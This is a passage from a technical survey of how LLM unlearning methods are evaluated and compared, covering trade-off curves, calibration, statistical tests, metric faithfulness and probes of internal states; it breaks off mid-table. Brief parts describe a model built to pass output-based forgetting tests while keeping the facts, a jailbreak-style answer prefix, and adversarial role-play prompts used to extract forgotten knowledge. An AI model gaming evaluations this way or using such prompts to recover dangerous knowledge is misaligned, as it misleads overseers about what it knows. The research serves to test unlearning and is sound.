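When researchers compare two unlearning methods, one often forgets more while the other retains more. The comparison needs both numbers, because a model that outputs only nonsense forgets everything. In *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2025) ran several methods on TOFU and measured extraction strength, which falls as a model loses the exact wording of an answer. With Llama-2-7B and 200 target questions, gradient ascent lowered extraction strength from 0.77 to 0.00 on the targets and from 0.83 to 0.00 on the controls. NPO lowered it to 0.09 on the targets and 0.50 on the controls.

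### The trade-off curve

Most methods have a setting for their strength, such as the learning rate, the number of training steps or the weight given to the retain set. Changing it moves the model along a trade-off curve. In this invented example, each cell gives the forget rate and then the retention:

| Method | Weak setting | Medium setting | Strong setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40%, 97% | 70%, 92% | 90%, 75% |
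| B | 30%, 96% | 60%, 90% | 85%, 70% |

Suppose method A is better than method B at every strength. If a paper tests A only at its strong setting and B only at its medium one, A will appear to forget more and B to retain more. Readers may then conclude that the methods suit different needs, when the difference comes from the settings. Singh and colleagues avoid this problem by varying the weight on the retain set and plotting the whole curve for each method.

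A result is Pareto-optimal if no other result is at least as good on both measures and better on one, so a result can qualify even if it is very poor on one measure. In one TOFU experiment with GPT-2 Medium, *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (2026) found four Pareto-optimal results. It measured retention by perplexity on retained text, which is 1 for a model that predicts every token with certainty and rises as the model gets worse. DPO had a perplexity of 1.24 but a leakage score of 99.9%, so it had forgotten almost nothing. GRU had the lowest leakage overall, 38.1%, but its perplexity was 79. The paper's own method, GraphSU, had 46.8% leakage and a perplexity of 3.3, and it has the lowest leakage under any perplexity limit from 5 to 50.

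Some papers, such as *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025), reduce the curve to the area under it. The area also counts strengths that nobody would use, so a method can score better on area but do worse at the level of retention a developer needs. *RULE* (2025), which presents a reinforcement learning method unrelated to the RULE of Reisizadeh and colleagues, limits this problem by setting a minimum retention score. It treats models below 0.4 as collapsed and repeats the comparison with minimums up to 0.7.

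### Calibration to equal retention

Wang and colleagues propose bringing all methods to about the same retention and then comparing only what they have forgotten. They do this by mixing the weights of the model before unlearning, θ₀, with the weights after it, θ:

mixed weights = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ.

With α = 0 this is the original model, and with α = 1 it is the unlearned one. The procedure has three steps:

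1. Measure extraction strength on the control questions before unlearning.
2. Search for the largest α at which the mixed model keeps a set share of that score. Wang and colleagues use 90% for Llama-2-7B and 95% for Phi-1.5.
3. Compare the mixed models' extraction strength on the target questions, where lower is better.

These are the results for Llama-2-7B with 200 target questions. KL here means gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's output on retained data.

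| Method | Targets, raw | Controls, raw | Targets, calibrated | Controls, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| RMU | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| NPO | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.72 |
| KL | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.72 |

Gradient ascent drops from a tie for first place to last. Enough mixing to restore its control answers also restores most of the target answers, so its perfect raw score came mainly from general damage. NPO gains a lot of retention while forgetting almost as much as before.

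Control scores still range from 0.71 to 0.78 after calibration, although the comparison assumes equal retention. Three of the four are below the threshold, which is 90% of 0.83, or about 0.74. A likely cause is that the published search procedure returns the last mixture it tried, even if that mixture failed. The unequal retention favours methods with lower control scores, but not by enough to account for gradient ascent's poor result. Linear interpolation between its results at two thresholds gives a target score of about 0.62 at a control score of 0.72.

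The choice of threshold matters more. The table shows calibrated target scores in a separate experiment with the same model and forget set.

| Method | Keep 40% | Keep 60% | Keep 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Gradient difference | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| NPO | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| RMU | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Training towards "I don't know" | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.55 |

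On this model, gradient ascent goes from third to last and NPO from fourth to second across the thresholds, although Wang and colleagues write that the ranking stays the same. The lower thresholds are also unfair to NPO, because mixing in the original model can only raise a method's retention, and NPO already retained more than these thresholds require. At the 40% threshold its control score was 0.54, compared with 0.31 to 0.35 for the other methods. NPO's target score also falls as the threshold rises from 60% to 90%, although mixing in more of the original model should raise it, so these figures may not all come from the same unlearned model.

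Calibrated scores also still depend on how strongly a method was applied before calibration. When Wang and colleagues stopped KL after two passes over the data instead of five, its calibrated scores improved to 0.02 on the targets and 0.79 on the controls. Mixing a heavily unlearned model with the original is therefore not equivalent to unlearning lightly. Dorna and colleagues add that the comparison uses only extraction strength, for both targets and controls, so it cannot detect over-forgetting or gibberish replies to target questions. Calibration can expose methods that forget by breaking the model, but it is too rough to separate methods that perform similarly.

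### Model utility and the harmonic mean

TOFU's model utility combines its control results into one score. Maini and colleagues use three control sets at increasing distance from the targets: other invented authors, real authors and world facts. On each set they measure answer probability, ROUGE-L recall and a version of the truth ratio in which higher is better (1 minus the ratio, or zero if that is negative). Model utility is the harmonic mean of these nine values:

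model utility = 9 / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/x₉).

If eight values are 0.8 and the ninth is 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.72 but the harmonic mean is 9/(10 + 10), or 0.45. If the ninth falls to 0.01, the ordinary average is still 0.71, while the harmonic mean drops to 0.08. A single low value pulls down CounterFact's edit score in the same way.

Model utility alone does not show which values fell, because nine values of 0.45 also give a score of 0.45. The penalty also gives extra weight to values that were low before unlearning. A fall from 0.4 to 0.3 adds six times as much to the sum in the denominator as a fall from 0.9 to 0.8. A paper that reports model utility should therefore include the nine values for both the original and the unlearned model.

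### OpenUnlearning's ranking of eight methods

Dorna and colleagues ranked eight methods on TOFU's largest forget set, using a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. They combined ten measures into scores for forgetting, privacy and utility, then took the harmonic mean of the three as the overall score. The forgetting score is higher when less knowledge remains. The privacy score is higher when membership tests give similar results for the unlearned model and the reference model. The utility score combines model utility with a check for gibberish.

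The last two columns combine the scores in other ways. One leaves out privacy, as Dorna and colleagues did in a second ranking, and the other is the ordinary average of the three scores.

| Model or method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Overall | Without privacy | Ordinary average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
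| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 | 0.59 |

(SimNPO is a simplified NPO. UNDIAL trains the model on its own predictions with the old answer made less likely. AltPO trains it towards plausible false answers, and the two Idk methods towards "I don't know".)

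Gradient difference has by far the highest forgetting score, 0.97, but comes last overall. The reference model scores 0.31, so 0.97 means severe over-forgetting, which the membership tests detect. Because the overall score is a harmonic mean, a privacy score of 0.003 brings it close to zero. Gradient difference would come second under an ordinary average, and it comes first when privacy is left out.

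The ranking without privacy is seriously flawed if the aim is to undo the effect of particular data. The reference model is the ideal result for that aim, but it scores 0.47, lower than six of the eight methods. (The paper prints 0.58 for it in both rankings, but the two-part formula gives 0.47.) Leaving out privacy is reasonable when the aim is to remove dangerous knowledge. Researchers should therefore choose the ranking rule based on their aim, before they see the results.

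### Rankings of editing methods

The scoring method can also change the order of editing methods, as Pohl and colleagues found with MEMIT, which came first or last on the same CounterFact edits depending on how they marked the answers. They also varied the number of edits made at once. These are the percentages of MQuAKE questions that GPT-J answered correctly, by string match:

| Method | 1 edit | 64 edits | 2,048 edits |
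|---|---|---|---|
| All new facts in the prompt | 37.7 | 16.7 | 6.9 |
| Four most relevant facts in the prompt | 36.7 | 16.2 | 10.7 |
| LoRA | 15.3 | 13.3 | 22.2 |
| MEMIT | 14.8 | 14.2 | 11.7 |

Putting all the facts in the prompt works best for one edit but worst for 2,048, because facts beyond the prompt's maximum length are cut off. MEMIT ranks last for one edit, but its performance drops little as the number of edits grows, and LoRA rises from third to first. Pohl and colleagues tuned LoRA only for batches of 16, so its results at other batch sizes may understate what it can do.

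LoRA's first place also depends on ignoring the controls. After 2,048 edits with LoRA, the model's perplexity on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, had risen from 4.1 to 93, compared with 4.4 with MEMIT. A developer with thousands of edits to make would probably prefer MEMIT despite its lower score on the new facts.

### How much a small set can show

All these scores come from a limited number of questions. If an unlearned model reveals none of 40 facts, its true leak rate on similar questions may still be above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of no leaks in 40 independent questions is (1 − p)⁴⁰, which is 5% when p is 7.2%. The 95% upper confidence limit on the leak rate is therefore about 7%. With no leaks in 400 questions, the limit is about 0.75%. When there are no leaks, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of questions.

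The forget rate of 85% in the opening example comes from 136 lost answers out of 160, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 90%. Another method with a forget rate of 82% could easily be as good. Larger tests make smaller differences detectable. The unlearned model that scored 29.3% on WMDP's 1,273 biosecurity questions has an interval of roughly 27% to 32%, so sampling error alone would not explain why it scored above the 25% expected from guessing.

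### Testing losses against gains

Before-and-after results come from the same questions, and a test that uses this pairing is usually more sensitive. In the opening example, control accuracy fell from 320 to 304 out of 400. If these were two separate sets of 400 questions, a standard test would give a p-value of 0.17, so the drop could easily be chance. But the model gave an answer of the same correctness both times on 352 of the questions, and these carry no information about the direction of change. McNemar's test uses only the 48 that changed, of which the model lost b = 32 and gained c = 16:

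χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 15² / 48 = 4.7.

This gives a p-value of about 0.03. If each of the 48 changes were equally likely to be a loss or a gain, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3% of the time, so the drop is probably real.

The same two accuracies could also come from 16 losses and no gains, with a p-value of about 0.00003, or from 96 losses and 80 gains, with a p-value of 0.26. In the last case, retention is only 70%, yet the result is not significant. McNemar's test shows only whether accuracy fell, meaning whether losses outnumber gains, so a report on side effects should also include retention.

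In *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, Raeesi and Roed (2026) apply the test to models that look up facts in a database instead of storing them in their weights. They deleted facts from the database, then asked each question once with database search on and once with it off. They use the formula above when more than 25 answers change and an exact coin-toss calculation otherwise. With the database released alongside the model, four of 600 answers were right only with search on, and none were right only with search off. The p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 0.125, which Raeesi and Roed interpret as a sign of too little data rather than as evidence that search makes no difference. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least six changed answers, even if they all change in the same direction.

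### Why a high forget quality can mean little

TOFU's forget quality is a p-value too, and a high value counts as success. But a small set of questions also makes the p-value high. The table applies the Kolmogorov-Smirnov approximation given earlier to three sizes of forget set. The gap is the largest distance between the truth-ratio curves of the unlearned model and the reference model.

| Questions per model | p-value for a gap of 0.1 | p-value for a gap of 0.2 | Smallest gap with p below 0.05 |
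|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | about 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 200 | 0.27 | 0.0007 | 0.14 |
| 400 | 0.04 | 0.0000002 | 0.10 |

A gap of 0.2 passes easily with 40 questions but fails by a wide margin with 400. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* reported a forget quality of 0.99 on the 40-question set, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.1. The same gap on 400 questions would give a forget quality of 0.04, which fails under the usual threshold.

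High forget quality on a small set is therefore weak evidence that a model matches the reference model. Reporting the gap between the two would help, because it doesn't automatically shrink when the set is small. A natural baseline is the gap between two reference models trained with different random seeds, since an unlearned model cannot be expected to match a reference model more closely than another reference model does.

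### Questions about the same person

The calculations so far treat questions as independent, but TOFU asks 20 questions about each author, so a set of 40 questions covers only two authors. If a method works well on one author and badly on the other, the 20 answers about each will tend to succeed or fail together.

A standard correction divides the number of questions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions per person and ρ is the correlation between answers about the same person. With m = 20 and an assumed ρ of 0.2, the divisor is 4.8, so the 40 questions carry about as much information as eight independent ones. Finding no leaks would then be compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 30%, compared with 7% if all 40 questions were independent. Two people are too few to estimate ρ. With more people, researchers can calculate an interval by repeatedly drawing people at random,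 each with all their questions, instead of drawing single questions.

Asking one question in several wordings causes the same problem. Raeesi and Roed's 600 pairs come from 100 facts, each written in six prompt styles, so they contain less information than 600 separate facts would.

### Random seeds

Asking more questions reduces the error from the choice of questions, but it doesn't measure how much the results would change if the researchers trained or unlearned the model again. Both processes involve random choices, such as the order of the training examples, and a random seed fixes them. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) repeated its experiments on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with four seeds. The results were close together for the first few unlearning steps and then spread steadily apart, so a single run is least reliable for the strongest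 unlearning settings.

Some methods' results vary little between runs. *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) tested its method, designed for models that fill in masked words, in three runs on TOFU with LLaDA-8B. ROUGE-L averaged 0.027 on the forget set (standard deviation 0.005) and 0.794 on the retain set (standard deviation 0.008). But three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. If the results follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from half to six times the measured one.

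The three runs also changed only the seeds for unlearning and evaluation. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) argues that this common practice is not enough, because the outcome can also depend on the seed used to train the original model. It demonstrates this mainly for image classifiers and reports the same problem for language models. Researchers who fine-tune a model on TOFU before unlearning can repeat that step with several seeds. Repeating a large model's original training takes too much compute, so conclusions apply only to that one model.

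### Choosing settings on the test questions

Dorna and colleagues allowed 27 tuning trials per method and selected settings by the harmonic mean of forgetting and utility. They left privacy out of the selection because it requires a reference model, which a developer would not have. This favours settings that forget as much as possible, and the final ranking then penalises those settings for over-forgetting. A gentler setting for gradient difference may have had a better overall score but not been selected.

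They also argue that tuning on the forget set is legitimate. In ordinary machine learning, a test set represents unseen data, but unlearning aims to erase this particular set, so a developer can reasonably keep adjusting a model until it has forgotten the material. However, the score used to guide those adjustments will overestimate forgetting on other questions about the same material. With 160 questions and a true forget rate of 85%, the standard error is 2.8 points. If 27 settings were equally good and their errors independent, the best-scoring one would look between five and six points better than it is. The real bias is smaller because all the settings are tested on the same questions, but it grows with the number of trials. A developer can remove this bias by selecting a setting on one set of questions and reporting results on another, with different wordings of the target facts and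 different controls.

Tuning can matter as much as the choice of method. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues with 200 target questions, gradient difference had a calibrated target score of 0.34 on Llama-2-7B, against 0.10 for KL (lower is better). That was with a retain-set weight of 2, which they used in all their main experiments. With a weight of 4, gradient difference scored 0.09, slightly better than KL, and with a weight of 10 it scored 0.45.

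## Testing whether a metric detects remaining knowledge

Every forgetting score rests on the assumption that a model with a low score has lost the knowledge. Researchers can check this by applying the metric to models whose training history they know. For example, they can train one model on a set of invented facts and another without them, so they know which one learned the facts. A good metric should distinguish the two models.

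### Sixty models with known histories

Dorna and colleagues included such a test in OpenUnlearning. They trained 60 versions of Llama-3.2-1B on TOFU data, 30 with the facts behind the 400 questions of the largest forget set and 30 without. The models with the facts learned them from the original answers, from reworded answers or from biographies. The others were trained on the retain set, either alone or with wrong answers to the forget-set questions or biographies of celebrities. Each group covers every combination of its three kinds of data, five learning rates and two stopping points.

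A metric's faithfulness is its AUC on these models. Pairing each model that learned the facts with each one that didn't gives 900 pairs, and the AUC is the share of pairs in which the model with the facts scores higher (ties count half). A useless metric would get 0.5. The truth ratio gets 0.95 and ROUGE gets 0.79, which means ROUGE puts about 190 of the 900 pairs in the wrong order. ROUGE is prone to errors on this test because the models trained on wrong answers learned the sentence pattern even though they lack the facts, and the models trained on biographies learned the facts but not that pattern.

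### Rounding and retraining

Dorna and colleagues also tested whether a metric's finding of successful unlearning still holds after the model's weights are rounded to 4 bits. Developers often do this to save memory, and it leaves each weight at one of 16 levels. Rounding adds no information about the forget set, so if old answers return afterwards, the earlier low score was misleading. Old answers probably return because unlearning at a low learning rate changes many weights by less than the gap between two levels, and rounding then gives them the same level as the original weights. The researchers therefore used such models, on which rounding has the most effect.

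The other change is one more pass of training on the forget set. Any model will learn something from it, so the comparison is with a reference model that meets the facts for the first time. With scores oriented so that higher means more knowledge, the two formulas are:

- Rounding robustness = min(score before rounding / score after rounding, 1).
- Retraining robustness = min(rise in the reference model's score / rise in the unlearned model's score, 1).

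If rounding raises a score from 0.40 to 0.50, rounding robustness is 0.8. If retraining raises the reference model's score by 0.2 and the unlearned model's by 0.4, retraining robustness is 0.5, because the unlearned model regained the facts twice as fast as a newcomer learned them. (The paper prints the rounding fraction upside down, but its text describes the version given here.)

The harmonic mean of the two values gives overall robustness, and the harmonic mean of robustness and faithfulness gives the overall score.

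| Metric | What it measures | Faithfulness | Rounding | Retraining | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | share of the answer left to complete once the model can finish it exactly | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorisation | share of answer tokens right under teacher forcing | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | preference for the right answer over wrong ones | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
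| Paraphrased probability | probability of a reworded right answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Paraphrased ROUGE | word overlap with a reworded right answer | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Probability | probability of the original answer | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| ZLib | membership test: loss divided by the text's compressed length | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| ROUGE | word overlap with the original answer | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
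| Jailbreak ROUGE | ROUGE after the added words "Sure, here is the answer:" | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Min-K | membership test: average log-probability of the least likely tokens | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| LOSS | membership test: average loss on the text | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Min-K++ | Min-K after standardising each token against the model's other predictions | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

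Extraction strength is 1 − k/n, where n is the number of tokens in the answer and k is how many of the first tokens the evaluator has to supply before the model completes the rest correctly. If each word counts as a token, the answer "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction" has ten tokens. A model that can reproduce the sentence pattern but not the genre needs at least the first nine, so it scores no more than 0.1. Exact memorisation would give the same model at least 0.8 for predicting the other eight words.

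Three of the four membership tests separate the two groups of models well, but their values change a lot after rounding. A conclusion about privacy based on them may therefore hold only for the exact weights that the evaluator tested.

Small differences in the table mean little, because an AUC near 0.92 has a standard error of roughly 0.04 with 30 models per group, and pairs of models from the same training run are not independent.

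### Different formulas and different models

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, repeated the test with changed robustness formulas. The original ones penalise a score that rises too much but not one that falls. Rounding can make a model write worse, and ROUGE then drops although the model has lost no knowledge. Their version penalises both directions:

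- Rounding robustness = 1 − |after − before| / (after + before).
- Retraining robustness = 1 − |u − r| / (|u| + |r|), where u and r are the changes in the unlearned and reference models' scores.

| Metric | Rounding, original | Rounding, repeat | Retraining, original | Retraining, repeat | Overall, original | Overall, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
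| Truth ratio | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| ROUGE | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Min-K | 0.48 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

Extraction strength still ranks first among the 12 metrics, while the truth ratio drops from third to ninth. The membership tests no longer appear unstable under rounding, but the new formula can't be the main reason. For a score that rises, the formula changes an old value q to 2q/(1 + q), which would raise Min-K from 0.48 to at most 0.65. The rest of the increase must come from the models, probably because the repeat included some that were unlearned at higher learning rates. A metric's stability under rounding therefore depends partly on how the models were unlearned.

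The ranking of metrics can also change with the setting. *Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to models that handle images, evaluating 13 metrics on LLaVA-1.5-7B. BLEU, which counts short word sequences shared with the reference answer, had the highest overall score, 0.95. The truth ratio, which was very unstable under retraining on the small text model, scored 0.99 for stability under retraining on LLaVA. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov comparison with a reference model was the most faithful metric, at 0.99, but it has an advantage because the models without the target knowledge resemble that reference model by design. Multiple-choice accuracy had a faithfulness of only 0.60, not far above chance.

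### Models that are neither trained nor untrained

OpenUnlearning's test uses one small model and one invented dataset, whose facts the model learned by fine-tuning. Results may differ for facts from a model's original training, which appear in many documents and wordings. Dorna and colleagues call for more realistic settings.

Faithfulness is also limited because it compares models with intact knowledge to models with none, whereas an unlearned model may fall between them. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) gives an example in which unlearning lowered answer probability from 0.98 to 0.06 and ROUGE from 1.00 to 0.20, but the model had reworded the answer and still included the key word, "English". *The Erasure Illusion* found a similar weakness in seven unlearning metrics, which depend heavily on how close the test sentences are to the forget set and misjudge text that follows from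 it in meaning but looks different.

Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, tested criteria directly on the in-between models. They taught invented facts to small models from five families, in 45 combinations of model and random seed, and produced 820 unlearned candidate models. One common criterion is closeness to a reference model on the wordings used in training. Candidates that this criterion rated as adequate still had a loss 2.82 lower on new wordings of the forgotten facts than on facts they had never learned, a factor of about 17 in probability.

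They also tested the reference model against their own criteria. It stayed within a fixed limit on damage to retained facts in only 11 of the 45 cases, so the limit was too strict, since no unlearning method should have to beat retraining. Retraining is also noisy, and repeating it changed the loss on a single fact by at most 0.93 in 90% of cases.

Their most reliable check doesn't need a reference model. For each fact, it takes the candidate's loss minus the loss of the base model, which never saw any of the invented facts. A rank test then compares these differences for the forgotten facts and for other invented facts that no model has learned. Systematically lower differences for the forgotten facts mean that knowledge remains. The check rejected the model before unlearning in all 45 cases and accepted the reference model in 44.

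The number of facts limits such a test. With four forgotten and four never-learned facts, the smallest possible p-value is 1/70, or 0.014. Correcting for 20 candidates lowers the significance threshold to 0.05/20, or 0.0025, so the test could never reject a candidate. With 16 never-learned facts, the smallest possible p-value is 1/4,845, or about 0.0002, and the test rejected 498 of the 820 candidates. Passing is still weak evidence of forgetting, because only 28% of the candidates that passed matched the never-learned level to within the noise of retraining.

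Yang and Yeung also built a model to cheat the tests by subtracting 10 from the output scores of the answers it was supposed to forget. It passed every output-based test in 12 of the 45 cases, even though the subtraction leaves the stored facts untouched. This is a good reason to look further inside the model.

### Reading the model's internal states

Lee, Kim and Jo adapted activation patching, which copies an internal state from one run of a model into another, to work between different models. Their measure uses the original model, which knows the facts, a reference model and the unlearned model:

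1. The original model reads a question and its answer, and the evaluator records the log-probability of the words that carry the fact.
2. At one layer, the evaluator replaces the original model's states with the reference model's, at the positions that predict those words. The log-probability falls by r. Layers where r exceeds 0.05 count as holding the knowledge.
3. The evaluator does the same with the unlearned model's states, and the log-probability falls by u.
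4. The layer's erasure is u/r, limited to the range from 0 to 1. The depth score is the average erasure over the counted layers, weighted by r.

A score of 1 means that the unlearned model's states are as uninformative as the reference model's. The table shows results for some layers on one question whose answer is "historical fiction", after DPO training towards "I don't know". The last column uses the logit lens, which feeds an intermediate state directly into the original model's output layer.

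| Layer | Fall with reference states | Fall with unlearned states | Erasure, patching | Erasure, logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.05 | −0.06 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| 11 | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| 13 | 1.30 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 1.00 |
| 15 (last) | 1.71 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| All counted layers | | | 0.21 | 0.80 |

The middle layers appear to have lost the fact when read with the logit lens. Patching shows that the original model's later layers can still use those states, so unlearning has moved the information into a form that the output layer can't read directly. But even the last layer has lost only a quarter of the information. The evaluator supplies the start of the sentence, which bypasses the learned "I don't know", so testing the model's outputs with the same start might also have revealed the fact.

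The depth score ranked first among 20 metrics in the paper that introduced it, with a faithfulness of 0.97 and an overall score of 0.95. The logit lens had 0.90 and extraction strength 0.88. A measure of how similarly two models arrange their representations came last, at 0.05, so access to a model's internals isn't enough to make a metric good. A test on models trained without part of the forget set is more convincing than the ranking. The 1-billion-parameter model scored 0.15 when 10% of the set was missing from training and 0.50 when 50% was missing.

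Lee, Kim and Jo tested the score only on TOFU. The score is capped at 1, so it can't show over-forgetting. Its scale requires a reference model, although a version without one ranked 150 unlearned models in almost the same order.

In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) attach a decoder, a copy of the model's output layer, to each internal layer. They train each decoder to produce the answers to 80% of the forget set and test it on the other 20%. On one MUSE question whose correct answer is the year 2005, a model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, but the decoder at layer 28 produced 2005. On TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, the decoders generally recovered more knowledge than the models' own outputs revealed.

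The paper also explains how this can happen. Suppose that moving the internal state in some direction adds the same amount to the score of every word in the vocabulary. Converting scores to probabilities cancels the equal addition, so the output doesn't change, but a new decoder can still read information stored along that direction.

### Traces of facts the model no longer gives

Ordinary training can leave similar traces. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts one after another. When they trained each fact by repeating one statement, the model ended up answering only 1% of questions about the earlier facts correctly. In the 54 cases where it failed every question about a fact (counting each fact once per random seed), the statement of the fact still kept a median of 69% of the log-probability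 it had gained when the model learned it.

The figure is easy to misread because the scale is logarithmic. Suppose learning raises a statement's log-probability from −20 to −4, and later training lowers it to −9. The statement keeps 11 of the 16 points it gained, or 69%, but it is now about 150 times less probable than at its peak, though still about 60,000 times more probable than before learning. A model can therefore retain a large trace of a fact and still completely fail to answer with it. Of the 327 wrong answers in these cases, 225 contained material from facts taught later, which suggests that newer facts were crowding out the old ones. O'Neill and colleagues say that they have not shown the forgotten facts to be recoverable.

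Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, did recover some forgotten facts. They study spurious forgetting, in which a model stops giving facts that it still stores. They trained a small model on two groups of invented people, drawing each group's hometowns, employers and other details from a separate list. They then taught it new people whose details all came from the second list. Recall of the first group collapsed, partly returned while the model trained only on the new people, and later declined slowly.

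They split the change in the model's output scores for each old fact into two parts:

change for fact a = c + vₐ,

where c is the average change over all old facts of that type and vₐ is the rest. Subtracting c removed the collapse. The new training had pushed every old fact towards the second list by about the same amount, which hid the first group's answers but left the differences between them intact. The slow decline came from vₐ, which damages facts individually.

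In OLMo 2 1B, a language model trained on real text, removing the single strongest direction from the update to each weight matrix restored most of the lost CounterFact answers. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

### Whether a trace counts as knowledge

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude from their decoders that unlearning methods create an illusion of forgetting. On this view, a fact that someone can extract from the model is still there, even if the model doesn't state it. The opposing view is that knowledge has to be usable. On that view, a raised log-probability that never changes an answer is only left over from training, and a decoder trained on answers may have learned them itself instead of reading them from the model.

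That last objection has force on TOFU, where 20 questions concern each author. A decoder that trains on 16 of them may be able to guess the other four. The model may also guess well without having learned the facts: *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) found that TOFU's reference model often answers forget-set questions correctly, including some that look hard to infer. These controls separate the two readings:

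| Control | If the model kept the fact | If the test supplied or guessed it |
|---|---|---|
| Train the same decoder on a reference model | it recovers far fewer answers | it recovers about as many |
| Train the decoder on some people and test it on others | it still recovers answers | its success disappears |
| Track similar statements that the model never learned | their log-probability rises much less | it rises about as much |
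| Remove a random part of the update, equal in size | the answers stay lost | they return as well |

The depth score is stronger evidence than a decoder's raw success because it includes a comparison with the reference model. The main decoder results compare unlearned models with the original model and with their own outputs, and neither comparison shows what a decoder could get from a model that never learned the facts. Dorna and colleagues tried a decoder trained only on retained data, which cannot have learned the forgotten answers. It performed so badly on every metric that they left it out of their ranking, so it doesn't settle whether decoders detect remaining knowledge. The 69% result needs the control in the third row, because training on many short statements could make any statement of that form more probable.

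Even with these controls, a decoder shows only that the information is present. Showing that the model can use it requires getting the model to answer again without giving it the answer. Palit and colleagues come closest to this, since the direction they remove comes from training on new facts and contains nothing about the old ones. However, finding that direction requires the original weights, and their result concerns ordinary fine-tuning. Repeating the experiment on models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO, again with a random direction as the control, would show whether deliberate unlearning hides facts in the same way.

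The two readings also matter differently depending on the aim of unlearning. If the aim is privacy, a trace that the model can't use is still a problem if it reveals that a person's record was in the training data, which it may. If the aim is to remove dangerous knowledge, the trace matters only if someone can use it to recover the answers.

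## What the numbers show about safety

Developers apply unlearning to dangerous knowledge to make harm less likely, but a forget rate measures only how a model answers a particular set of questions. A developer might make any of five claims about an unlearned model, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Does a high forget rate with good retention support it? |
|---|---|---|
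| The model fails these questions | the same questions before and after, corrected for guessing | yes |
| It also fails reworded questions | new wordings, formats and languages, with a reference model's score on each | only if the target questions include them |
| Nobody can recover the knowledge with reasonable effort | skilled attempts through prompts and retraining, with a stated budget | no |
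| The model cannot help with the dangerous task | people or AI agents attempting a safe version of the task, with and without the model | no |
| Harm is less likely | all of the above, plus who might try, what else they could use and which other safeguards they would meet | no |

The claims get stronger down the table, but a later one can hold even when an earlier one fails. For example, harm may still be less likely if only an expert can recover the knowledge, because most people who might misuse the model are not experts.

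### Adversarial questions

Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, tested whether models with good forgetting scores still reveal the forgotten information when given adversarial prompts. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on all of TOFU's invented author biographies, then used each of four methods to make it unlearn 40 questions about two of those authors. A second model wrote adversarial prompts in eight styles, such as role-play and appeals to authority, and revised the ones that failed. A judging model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the reference answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a leak.

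| Method | Forget quality | Average leak rate | Lowest and highest rate by style |
|---|---|---|---|
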